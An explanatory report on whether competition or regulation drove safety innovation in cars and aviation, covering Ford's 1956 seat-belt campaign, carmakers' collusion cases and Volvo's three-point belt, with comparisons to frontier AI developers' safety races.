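# Safety innovation under competition in the automobile and aviation industries

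## How competition and regulation can each affect safety

Safety innovation in the automobile and aviation industries covers the devices, designs, tests and practices that make cars and aircraft less likely to injure people, or make the injuries less severe. The main question about its history is when rival firms made their products safer unprompted, and when the law had to make them do it. People who study frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, ask it because those companies are rivals too, and Axios, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), reported that they were loosening safeguards in the race to be first. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a regulator of AI modelled on the American aviation regulator, while David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, replies that AI models would then wait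 in long queues for approval, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

### Invention, adoption and diffusion

The invention, adoption and diffusion of a safety advance can happen decades apart. Invention is the making of a device or method that works. Adoption is a first firm's decision to put it into products that customers can buy. Diffusion is its spread to rival firms, and then to the products in use. Popular accounts tend to merge these events by crediting one company with the advance. A carmaker can deserve credit for adopting something it did not invent, but neither invention nor adoption protects a person driving a rival's car until the advance spreads to that car.

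Most of the benefit therefore depends on how widely a technology spreads, and in cars this happens slowly. A new feature usually starts as an expensive option on luxury models and becomes standard on ordinary ones years later. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an offshoot of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimated that a safety technology typically takes at least three decades to reach 95% of the vehicles on the road, according to *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012). A 2024 HLDI study again estimated that reaching most vehicles usually takes decades.

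Part of that delay comes from how slowly people replace their cars, not from carmakers' reluctance. At the time of the 2012 estimate, Americans had some 240 million registered vehicles and bought about 10 million new passenger cars a year, so even a device fitted to every new car from the start would have needed at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet. Rear cameras first appeared in model year 2002 and later became compulsory on new vehicles, yet IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* forecast only that more than half of registered vehicles would have them by 2023. Competition or a law can shorten the time until every carmaker fits a device to its new cars, but neither does much to change how long people keep their old ones.

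### Four forces that act on safety

Customer demand can push firms to make safer products without government involvement. If buyers think a product is dangerous, they avoid it or pay less for it. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives examples. Audi's US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 after reports that its cars were prone to sudden acceleration. An American study later attributed the problem to the drivers, so customers may have punished Audi for a defect that its cars did not have. Demand can also reward a firm, as it did Cirrus Design, which became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in large part because its planes carried a parachute that could lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

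A firm that injures people may also have to compensate them, and its reputation may suffer. Reputation matters most to large firms, which often sell several product lines and plan to stay in business for a long time. It is less clear how much liability adds to safety. Polinsky and Shavell think it adds little for cars and other widely sold goods, because demand and regulation already push firms towards safety. Liability had produced no measurable gain in safety in any of the few widely sold products that researchers had studied, and the two sides spent more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reached a victim. Law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticised this view, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

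A mandate is a legal rule that every firm must meet a safety requirement. It most directly affects how widely safety devices are adopted, since a government can more easily require all carmakers to fit an existing device than order someone to invent one. Its great advantage is that no firm loses sales to a less careful rival by complying. Its weakness is that regulators may lack information about the risk. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that regulators who cannot assess a risk may be too strict or too lax, and that bad rules can discourage innovation or even increase the danger.

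In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. It sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, binding performance rules for new vehicles, and publishes crash-test results and recalls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees airlines and certifies aircraft, meaning it must approve a design before the aircraft may carry passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot regulate.

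The fourth force is pooled learning. When an aircraft crashes because of a hidden fault, every airline that flies the same type faces the same danger, and the cause, once found, is easy to share. The same is true of near misses, which are events that could have caused an accident but did not. But competition gives firms a reason to withhold what they learn. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel argues that when safety helps to sell a product, AI companies have an incentive not to share their safety advances, even if the public would gain. This incentive grows as safety has more influence on sales.

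### Why customer demand can fail

Buyers cannot see a car's safety as they can its colour or price. Any one driver rarely has a serious crash, so years of personal experience reveal little about which car protects its occupants better. Aircraft passengers are even less able to judge safety because, as Askell and colleagues observe, consumers cannot directly evaluate aviation software. Polinsky and Shavell add that sales respond weakly when harm is small, infrequent, slow to appear, or hard to trace to the product, or when the maker conceals it.

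Cars and aircraft are nonetheless among the products whose safety consumer demand should improve most. Journalists and regulators have strong reasons to look for faults in products that tens of thousands of people use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a related comparison with social media. People can usually tell when a vehicle has failed, and its maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still argue over what harm a social media feed has done. If demand does not make even cars and aircraft safe enough, it is unlikely to do better for products whose harm is harder to trace.

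People do not always act on a known benefit. Arnould and Grabowski (1981) noted in *Auto Safety Regulation* that fewer than 20% of car occupants used their seat belts, although many studies had found belts highly effective.

Some harm also falls on people who took no part in the sale, which economists call an externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The fault endangered not only the owners but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. A perfectly informed but entirely selfish buyer would pay nothing for a device that protects only pedestrians. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell, who doubt the value of liability to customers, find the case for liability to strangers stronger.

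Copying can discourage invention because one firm pays for the research, the failed prototypes and the effort of persuading the public, and its rivals then use the result for free. Arbel calls this the appropriability problem. Yet free copying is also the quickest way for an invention to spread. A patent rewards the inventor by letting it charge rivals or shut them out, which slows the spread of a device that might save the lives of the rivals' customers.

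### The case for rivalry

The opposite argument starts from what regulators don't know. Nobody knows in advance which safety device will work on real roads, at what cost, or whether people will put up with it. The economist Friedrich Hayek, in a 1968 lecture published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown, or at least unused. In safety, this means that several firms try different ideas, buyers choose among them, and rivals copy what sells. The Cirrus parachute is a good example, because one company took the risk and its sales showed that pilots valued the result. Even Amodei, who favours binding rules for AI, grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs.

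Competition reveals what buyers will pay for. It reveals much less about what pedestrians would pay to be safer, and it can mislead when buyers are wrong about a risk, as Audi's customers may have been. Hayek's argument is therefore strongest for devices that protect buyers in ways they can recognise.

### Two carmakers and a $25 device

A carmaker that adds a safety device without raising its price may have to win many buyers from its rivals to keep its profit from falling. Suppose that carmakers A and B each sell 1 million cars a year at a profit of $200 a car, so each earns $200 million. A adds a safety device that costs $25 a car and keeps its price the same, so its profit per car falls to $175. To earn $200 million again, A must sell $200 million ÷ $175, or about 1,142,900 cars. It would have to win about 142,900 of B's buyers, or 14.3% of them.

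That sum doesn't include the number of lives the device saves, which matters to A only if it changes what buyers do. The device's cost matters a great deal, because at $100 a car, A would have to take all of B's customers.

If buyers will pay $25 more for the safer car, A still makes $200 a car and breaks even without winning any of B's buyers. If they will pay only $15 more, A makes $190 a car and needs to win about 52,600 of B's buyers to break even.

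A published safety rating can increase the number of buyers who switch. Suppose the price stays the same and 200,000 of B's buyers would switch to a safer car if they knew of one, but advertising reaches only a quarter of them. A then gains 50,000 buyers and earns $183.75 million, less than it did before. If an independent body crash-tests both cars and publishes the results, all 200,000 find out. A then sells 1.2 million cars and earns $210 million, while B sells only 800,000 and earns $160 million. B can raise its earnings to $175 million by fitting the device too, which wins its customers back.

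| Yearly profit, price unchanged | Neither firm fits it | Only A fits it | Both fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | A $200m, B $200m | A $183.75m, B $190m | A $175m, B $175m |
| Published rating | A $200m, B $200m | A $210m, B $160m | A $175m, B $175m |

With the rating, A gains $10 million a year until B copies it, and then ends up $25 million a year worse off than at the start. A would prefer that neither firm had begun, but it cannot count on that because B has the same incentive to move first. Askell and colleagues note that the same thing happens in a price war, where each firm acts in its own interest and the firms lose as a group while their customers gain. A and B would both benefit from agreeing not to compete on safety.

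If the law requires both firms to fit the device, neither can lose buyers to a rival that leaves it out. At the old price, each earns $175 million. They will probably raise their prices, and if both add the full $25 and nobody gives up buying a car, each returns to $200 million. The device still costs $50 million a year across the two firms. The value of the rule depends on how much harm the device prevents. If it prevents $100 of harm per car, the rule prevents $200 million of harm a year for that $50 million. If the regulator has overestimated the benefit and the true figure is $10, the rule wastes money on every car sold. For a device that protects only pedestrians, a rating might influence hardly any buyers, and a mandate may be the only one of these changes that gets firms to fit it.

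### Races to the bottom and to the top

In the same example without a rating, the firms can also end up removing a safety device that both already have. If B quietly removes the device, it saves $25 a car, loses 50,000 buyers and earns $190 million instead of $175 million. A then does better by removing it too. This is a race to the bottom, in which firms cut safety because rivals who do so gain. With the rating, there is instead a race to the top, in which a firm gains by being safer, so its rivals copy it.

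In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call races to the bottom extremely common across industries, and include steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early twentieth-century aviation among their examples. They argue that these races happened because firms could push the cost of poor safety onto other people, and that such races end once regulation makes the firms bear it. Their list does not show how often competing firms avoided such a race. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not constantly race to the bottom. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. If they are right, an industry's good safety practices today are poor evidence that competition alone maintains them.

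Much of the current use of the phrase "race to the top" comes from Anthropic, Amodei's company. In *Don’t rely on a race to the top*, Adler (2025) accepts that competitive pressure can improve safety but distinguishes "creating pressure to be safer" from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Adler calls this gap the adoption problem. In the terms used for cars and aircraft, it is a problem of diffusion to the last and least willing firm. Even when a race to the top is real, that firm's customers can go unprotected for years.

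### Questions to ask of each case

Four questions make it possible to compare episodes as different as a seat belt and an airline's incident reports.

- Could buyers see the gain in safety before they paid?
- Did the innovator profit, through higher sales or a higher price?
- Did rivals copy the innovation before any law required it?
- How long did it take to reach the other firms, and then most of the products in use?

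A firm that expects a safety mandate may fit a device early to get ahead of the rule or to influence it, which from the outside looks just like a response to customers. Judging regulation's role by the date of a law can therefore underestimate it, or overestimate it if most firms had already fitted the device by the time the rule took effect.

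## Ford's 1956 safety campaign and the carmakers' response

In September 1955 the Ford Motor Company launched its 1956 cars with a national advertising campaign about surviving a crash. Carmakers competed mainly on looks and horsepower, and none had ever made safety a major selling point. Ford dropped the theme within a year, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". But Ronan (1979) argued in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, that safety had sold well. Much of Ronan's account of events inside the companies came from magazine articles and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, so a good deal of the evidence about the motives of General Motors (GM) came from its critics.

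### Crash research in aviation and at Cornell

The research behind Ford's campaign began with aircraft. Early pilots wore belts to avoid falling out, and American researchers began, mostly in the 1940s, to study how belts might help people survive a crash. Hugh DeHaven, who started a crash injury programme at Cornell University in 1940, wanted to know why some people survived falls from great heights. His studies of aircraft accidents led to the "packaging" principle, the idea that a passenger, like a fragile object in a box, is hurt less when held in place. In 1947 the US Air Force used rocket sleds to simulate sudden stops, and found that a properly restrained person could withstand a force of 4,870 pounds without injury. A Cornell study of 1,039 survivors of light aircraft crashes, published in 1953, gave strong evidence that belts had protected them.

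Much less was known about what hurt people inside cars. In 1949, Elmer Paul, an Indiana police sergeant, began a project in which officers recorded detailed information about the injuries in fatal accidents. Cornell expanded it in 1953 to cover injuries of every severity in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina. For 60 days, patrolmen and doctors filled out long forms on the damage to every wrecked car and the injuries to every person in it.

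Cornell's results, first published in December 1954, contradicted the popular belief that being "thrown clear" of a crash was safer. Cornell estimated that 20% of crash victims were hurt because they were thrown from the car, and that ejection more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Its researchers suggested seat belts and stronger door latches. Both would improve crashworthiness, meaning how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, and recommending them placed part of the responsibility for injuries on car designers.

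Ford had started crash research in 1951 under A. L. Haynes, a safety engineer who had spent eight years in aviation. In 1955 the company compared 81 cars that had seat belts with 81 that did not. It matched them by make, weight, year, seating position, type of accident, speed and point of impact, and how often the doors came open. Belts reduced injuries of any degree by about 60%.

The matching ruled out some alternative explanations, such as that the cars with belts had crashed at lower speeds. But 81 pairs is a small sample, especially for measuring the effect on deaths. Better support came later from Cornell's studies of thousands of accidents involving 1956 Fords, which also found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%. In the same cars, the new door latches cut door openings by up to 60% and the new steering wheel halved chest injuries.

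### GM's opposition

In 1955, Ford offered to pay for a larger Cornell study. John Moore, who had succeeded DeHaven as director, refused because money from a single company might make the results look biased. Haynes then arranged for Moore to approach Chrysler and GM. Chrysler immediately agreed to match Ford's grant. GM's engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, told Moore that GM had no interest in the project. Moore appealed, but GM's president and honorary chairman both upheld the decision.

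Ford and Chrysler paid $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of the project's budget. Their rival GM could also use the research, but it paid nothing until the industry's trade body took over the funding in 1958, and then contributed only indirectly.

In 1955 the Automobile Manufacturers Association, a trade body that GM dominated and to which Ford did not then belong, set up a committee to consider whether the industry should take an official position on seat belts. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired it, and engineers from Ford, Chrysler and several smaller companies signed its report. The committee wrote that belts were "not essential for safe driving". It added that recommending belts would be unethical, and that carmakers could not legally justify offering them even as an option, until someone established whether they helped or harmed people in major collisions.

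If every company had followed that advice, no carmaker would have offered seat belts in its new cars. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the association never released the report. Ronan's account of this episode relies on Harold Mehling's October 1955 article in *Bluebook Magazine*.

The committee's medical evidence was poor. Gandelot said that its members were impressed by research at Ohio State University, where experimenters had drugged dogs, strapped them into a cage and dropped it. Autopsies found heart damage and internal bleeding. But the experimenters had strapped window-washers' belts across the dogs' stomachs, so the test had little bearing on a person wearing a car's lap belt. An engineer at Cornell's laboratory pointed out that years of data on aircraft crashes had shown that injuries from belts were extremely rare.

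It was still somewhat uncertain how much protection seat belts gave in cars, and Chrysler's engineering vice-president, James Zeder, thought it might take many years to find out exactly. Chrysler decided that the evidence was already good enough to sell belts to drivers who wanted them, while GM treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

GM held that preventing accidents was a job for driver education, policing and road design. It also had a commercial reason to avoid the subject of safety. According to one critic, it believed that any hint that driving was less than fun hurt business. If that was right, Ford's advertisements could put people off buying cars altogether, not just move buyers from one company to another, and every carmaker would have a reason to want Ford to keep quiet.

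### What Ford sold and how rivals responded

Ford called its safety features "Lifeguard Design". Every 1956 Ford had door latches with hardened steel plates to keep the doors from springing open. The hub of the steering wheel sat six inches below the rim, so the wheel would collapse slowly under the driver's weight. A plastic backing on the mirror reduced flying glass. Padding for the instrument panel and sun visors was a $16 option.

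Seat belts were also optional, and were lap belts, since the three-point belt, which also crosses the chest, came later. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, lists the price as $9 in its entry on *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design* (1956), and the enthusiasts' website Curbside Classic specifies that this was per seat. Two front belts would therefore have cost $18, and Ford's $12 charge for installing a pair brings the total to the $30 that Ronan reports.

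Making seat belts standard would have been a large gamble. Each belt cost a manufacturer about $5, so five would have added $25 to the cost of a car. Ford expected to sell more than 1.5 million cars, so it would have spent more than $37.5 million on a device many customers might never use.

Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it, about $7.3 million, to promote safety. Moore introduced the new cars in a national television special. In live television tests, a crane lifted a car off the ground by a seat belt. Dealers received brochures that compared crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets. A month after the launch, a national survey found that almost 60% of car owners understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford.

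Robert McNamara, the vice-president who ran the Ford Division and later became US defence secretary, had pushed the campaign through. Ford's 1956 cars looked much like its 1955 cars, while GM had restyled its Chevrolets, so Ford expected a bad year and needed something else to advertise. McNamara also seems to have believed in safety for its own sake. To win over sceptical colleagues, he warned that the government would soon step in if carmakers did nothing.

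That warning was realistic. The American Medical Association had asked carmakers in 1954 to consider fitting seat belts, and by December 1955 legislators had introduced bills on them in the US Senate and several states. Rivalry with Chevrolet helps explain the campaign's timing, but Ford was also trying to get ahead of regulation.

Other carmakers offered belts well before any federal law required them. Chrysler announced in April 1955, months before Ford's campaign, that its dealers would install them. GM had said it would not provide belts, but by late autumn 1955 it had made them an option. Chevrolet also offered a padded dashboard but promoted neither feature heavily, according to Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first*. Ford's campaign had therefore pushed GM, its most reluctant rival, into selling belts while GM's own engineers were disparaging them.

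Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands of seat belt and put them through tests that Cornell's aeronautical laboratory had devised. Two-thirds failed, with faults including broken buckles, torn stitching and ruptured brackets. Belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs, both GM brands, were among those that failed.

Customers could not have spotted these faults in a showroom. A common standard would have helped them, but when the American Standards Association proposed to write one, the manufacturers' association called the work premature and the project was dropped. Ford, Chrysler and American Motors used the government's standard for aircraft belts instead. Competition had given GM's customers the option of a belt within months, but it had not ensured that the belt would hold.

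### Did safety sell?

Ronan reports that Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5% in 1956 and the industry's by 26.6%, which suggests that the campaign did Ford no particular harm. But Ronan also gives production totals that imply a fall of only 14.7% for the industry, so the sales figures are hard to trust and market shares are a better guide.

| Share of the US car market | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
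|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Motor Company, all brands | 27.6% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Ford brand | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Ford's share rose slightly in the year of the campaign, and 1956 was its best year since 1928 apart from 1954. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of crashes frightened customers away from Ford. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, on the website Mac's Motor City Garage, likewise finds little evidence of the sales disaster that car historians have often described.

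The Ford brand lost ground to Chevrolet, which advertised power and racing victories and increased its lead in market share from 0.9 percentage points to 3.2. GM's overall share stayed at 50.8%, however, so much of Chevrolet's gain may have come from GM's other brands. In 1957 Ford went back to advertising style and performance, and its brand overtook Chevrolet. The cars changed as well, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the advertising.

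Orders for the optional features are better evidence of demand. Customers ordered padding on 45% of 1956 Fords. In a press release, Ford compared this with the first-year figures for earlier options: 25% for automatic transmission, 6% for tinted glass and 4% for power steering. The comparison favors padding, which cost $16, much less than an automatic transmission, but 45% was still high for a feature few drivers had heard of a year earlier.

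Ford said that one in seven buyers (about 14%) ordered seat belts, while Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%. Shortages might account for some of the difference if customers ordered belts that never arrived. McNamara told a congressional committee that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers stocked. Across the industry, probably no more than 5% to 7% of 1956 car buyers bought belts.

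Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, close to 14% of the Ford Division's sales. In a company questionnaire, 14% of Ford buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. The officials may have reached this figure by counting all of those buyers as extra customers, although some would surely have bought a Ford anyway.

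Before Ford's campaign, the usual evidence that people disliked seat belts came from Nash Motors, a smaller carmaker. Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only about 1,000 had been used. George Romney, who later ran the company that succeeded Nash, told Congress that customers had wanted the belts taken out. But Curbside Classic points out that Nash had fitted the belts to cars with optional reclining seats and had not mentioned them in its sales literature. Customers had not asked for the belts and had heard little about why they might want them.

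The Nash and Ford figures also measure different things, since Nash counted belts used and Ford counted belts ordered, some of which buyers may never have fastened. Ford showed that determined advertising could persuade a sizeable minority of customers to pay for protection, but about six in seven still declined a $9 belt. Optional equipment would therefore have left most people unprotected, even at the company that promoted it hardest.

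### Why Ford retreated

The campaign was strongest in the autumn of 1955. Chevrolet began to pull away from Ford in late December, and in late January 1956 Ford's top managers ordered the public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. New advertisements without the safety theme appeared in March. By late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety.

Ford's executives attributed the end of the safety campaign to falling sales, but Ralph Nader blamed GM. By his account, a GM executive acting with the approval of GM's president telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign. GM executives also appealed to senior people at Ford who had once worked for GM, including Ford's chairman, Ernest Breech. They argued that Ford was spoiling the romance of driving and would hurt all carmakers' sales.

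The timing fits both poor sales and pressure from GM as explanations. GM certainly had a motive, and its efforts to keep the industry from endorsing belts make the calls believable. But Ronan's evidence for the calls comes from Nader and other critics writing years later. Ford's managers also did not need GM to tell them that safety was a dangerous subject, because many of the older executives had opposed McNamara's campaign from the start for that reason. Chevrolet's lead in sales gave them the argument they needed. Poor sales are enough to explain the retreat, though pressure from GM may have hastened it.

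Ford stopped advertising safety but kept the Lifeguard features, which remained available until at least the 1959 models, according to Mac's Motor City Garage. But Ford introduced no new safety features in 1957, and other carmakers cited its experience as proof that customers did not care about safety. The Henry Ford museum's entry on the advertisement *You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!* (1955) makes the narrower point that promoting safety did not lead to more car sales.

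### The claim of 200,000 needless deaths

Ronan writes that Ford's reversal set back car safety for almost a decade and that, on Ford's estimates, the ten-year delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. Ford believed that belts in all motor vehicles would cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, which would save 200,000 lives over ten years.

The claim of 200,000 lives saved over ten years would be right only if every vehicle on the road had belts from the first year and everyone wore them. Both were very unlikely, the first because old cars leave the road slowly. If the share of vehicles with belts had instead risen steadily from zero to 100% over the decade, half of all vehicles would have had belts on average. If one person in five had worn them, in line with the low belt use that Arnould and Grabowski noted in 1981, Ford's own estimate would then give 20,000 lives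 saved, a tenth of the claim.

That is still many people, but Ford's starting estimate was uncertain too. Other estimates of the reduction in deaths ranged from 35% to 50%, and Moore, whose project had collected the best data, refused to give a number. Nobody can know, either, whether rivals would have made seat belts standard if Ford had kept advertising them.

Ronan also suggests that the 1956 safety features helped lower the national death rate per mile, which fell sharply over the next few years. The features did protect people in the cars that had them, but so few of one year's new cars had belts that they could have made only a small difference to deaths nationwide.

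### When carmakers agreed not to compete

If Nader was right, one carmaker persuaded another to stop competing on safety. There is much better evidence that carmakers agreed with one another to limit competition over pollution and recycling. Those cases show how such agreements work, although they do not concern crash safety.

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, which had earlier shelved the report on seat belts. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents for them. Time reported in *Autos* that the government alleged they had been delaying these devices since as early as 1953.

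The companies settled, so no court decided whether the charge was true. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. States, cities and other parties then tried to block the settlement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). They hoped to force a trial or an admission of liability, which would have helped them sue for damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and in October 1969 the court approved a consent decree, a binding settlement with no admission of guilt. In the private lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

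The decree also barred the companies from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, as the Environmental Law Reporter notes in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court later narrowed the terms. Its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed companies to file joint statements and do lawful joint research, but still prohibited agreements to delay pollution controls or to not send individual statements to emission or safety regulators. Individual statements matter because a regulator who hears only the industry's agreed view may never learn that one company thinks a stricter standard is feasible.

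In Europe, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, admitted that they had coordinated the design of exhaust-cleaning systems for diesel cars between 2009 and 2014. These systems inject a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. According to the European Commission's letter in *Case AT.40178* (2021), the companies coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about average AdBlue consumption. A car that uses more fluid can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The agreement therefore gave the companies less reason to compete at cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required.

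The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, according to *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (EUbusiness, 2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. BMW Group replied in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it had consistently fitted tanks much larger than the agreed sizes, and that the Commission had recognised this. A company can join an agreement to limit competition and still depart from it in its own products.

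The carmakers' coordination was unlawful where it could discourage a company from doing better than its rivals. The Commission saw no reason to investigate further their joint software for dosing the fluid, their standard filler neck, or their discussions of quality standards. The standard neck let drivers use any bottle or pump, and there was no sign that it made the exhaust systems less effective.

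A British case from 2025 is closer to Ford's campaign because it concerned advertising. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Car industry settles competition law case*, ten manufacturers, including Ford, admitted agreeing not to advertise recyclability above the legal minimum of 85%. Mercedes-Benz also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. Most of the companies kept to it from 2002 to 2017. Their written agreement was meant to "avoid a competitive race", and when a company broke it, some of the others complained.

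## Volvo's three-point belt and its open patent

On 13 August 1959, a dealer in Kristianstad, Sweden, took delivery of a Volvo PV544, which Volvo (2009) calls the world's first car with standard three-point seat belts. The belts in Ford's 1956 campaign crossed only the lap, but the new belt, designed by Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin, also held the chest. Volvo now says it let every other carmaker use the patent for free, and the belt has become a popular example of a company putting lives before profit. There is good evidence that the belt worked, but much less for the story about the patent.

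### How the belt holds the body

A lap belt protects its wearer only if it stays low on the pelvis. If the wearer slides forward under the belt, which engineers call submarining, it rides over the hip bones and into the abdomen. It can then damage organs and fracture the lower spine, as Bohlin explained in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977). A lap belt also leaves the head and chest free to swing forward.

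A single diagonal strap across the chest leaves the hips loose. Volvo sold these belts from about 1957, and its accident investigators soon found that wearers could slide under the strap or be thrown out of the car if a door opened.

Bohlin's belt holds the chest and hips with one strap. The strap runs from a mounting near the outer shoulder, down across the chest to a buckle beside the inner hip, then back across the hips to the floor on the door side. The two halves form a V with the buckle at its point. The wearer can fasten the belt with one hand.

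The position of the buckle matters most, because in a crash the chest strap pulls upwards on it. In many rival belts the buckle sat on its own short strap, which gave the belt a Y shape, so the chest strap could drag the buckle and the lap strap up into the abdomen. Bohlin fixed the buckle low down and directly to the car's structure so that it could not move.

### What Volvo patented

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent in August 1958 and an American one a year later. The US Patent Office granted the American patent, number 3,043,625, in July 1962. In *Safety belt*, as the patent was titled, Bohlin acknowledged that other people had already combined a chest strap with a hip strap. But their belts put much of the load on the back of the seat, which could bend forward or tear loose, and the strap pressed down on the wearer's spine.

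The patent has two claims. The first covers a belt with a shoulder-level mounting on the car's body, a floor mounting on each side of the seat, and chest and hip straps that form a continuous sling. A fastener where the straps meet anchors them to the inner floor mounting, so that both stay in place during a sudden stop. The second claim adds that the sling is a single length of strap that slides through the fastener. Because the claims cover a particular geometry, rivals could still sell three-point belts of other shapes.

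### Where the idea came from

Belts for the chest and hips were more than fifty years old by then. The Frenchman Gustave-Désiré Leveau had patented one in 1903. The American patent office listed the 1955 Griswold patent for a combined shoulder and lap belt among the earlier work. Even Volvo Cars described Bohlin's belt as "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation" in a January 2009 press release.

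Much of the Swedish groundwork came from Vattenfall, the state power company, which did not sell cars. It had about 1,500 vehicles, and its employees' travel accidents rose sharply between 1953 and 1954. Vattenfall asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, but they showed little interest and argued that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous, as GM had feared in America. Vattenfall therefore told two of its own engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, to design a belt. They studied American research, dropped cars with dummies inside from a crane, and produced a diagonal belt that became the most common type in Sweden and much of Europe and remained so until the mid-1960s.

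Vattenfall's engineers may have gone further. According to the abstract of *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000), a history published by Vattenfall, the engineers' research included a belt that joined the diagonal strap to a lap strap. Vattenfall has an interest in claiming credit, but Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, also called the two engineers' work the basis for what followed.

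Other Swedish firms worked on three-point belts at about the same time as Volvo, or earlier. Saab tried a three-point harness in racing cars in 1956. The belt maker Klippan applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1957 and received it in 1961. Klippan lost the patent in 1965 after a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used such belts before Klippan applied, according to *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*, a history by Autoliv, which later merged with Klippan.

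Volvo hired Bohlin in 1958 from the aviation industry, where he had designed ejection seats and other safety equipment for pilots at Saab. Gunnar Engellau, Volvo's president since 1956, recruited him. A surgeon who advised Vattenfall on vehicle safety knew Engellau and made the case for belts to him. Engellau had also lost a relative in a road accident, a death that Volvo blames partly on the shortcomings of a two-point belt.

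Competition had little to do with the belt's invention, since no other carmaker was threatening to take Volvo's customers with a better one, but it had more to do with the decision to sell it. According to a company history, Volvo Cars (2009), Volvo's president, Engellau, saw the benefit of giving the firm a distinct profile, and safety was the obvious choice. Volvo was competing by being different, and Engellau believed in belts enough to fit them to every car on its home market without waiting for customers to ask.

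### Did Volvo give the patent away?

Volvo's January 2009 release says that the company "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. A second release, from August 2009, calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use for free. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile of the inventor, seems to place the decision around 1963, by which time Volvo had extended the belt to all its cars.

None of these accounts cites a document from the time. No licence terms, company letter or rival's statement from the 1950s or 1960s has turned up to show what Volvo offered, to whom, or when. Bohlin reviewed the belt's history at length in 1977 and 1981, and both times he noted that other carmakers had adopted its features but did not mention a free patent.

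In a popular meme, Volvo decides that the belt "had more value as a free life-saving tool than something to profit from". This is the best-known quotation about the decision, but it is certainly not from 1959. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking website, traced the words to a 2013 article by a British car website. It still judged the underlying story well documented, but its evidence was Volvo's own 2009 release and articles published since.

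Bohlin's omission doesn't disprove the story, because he was writing for safety specialists who may not have cared about licensing. No record has turned up of Volvo suing a rival over the belt or collecting royalties, so it probably did let others use the design. It is unknown whether Volvo made a public offer at the start or just never enforced its rights.

### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo also gave its rivals and regulators evidence, and this gift is much better documented. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) compared belted and unbelted people among 37,511 front-seat occupants of crashed cars, mostly of two models. Volvo says the data covered every collision involving its cars in Sweden over one year.

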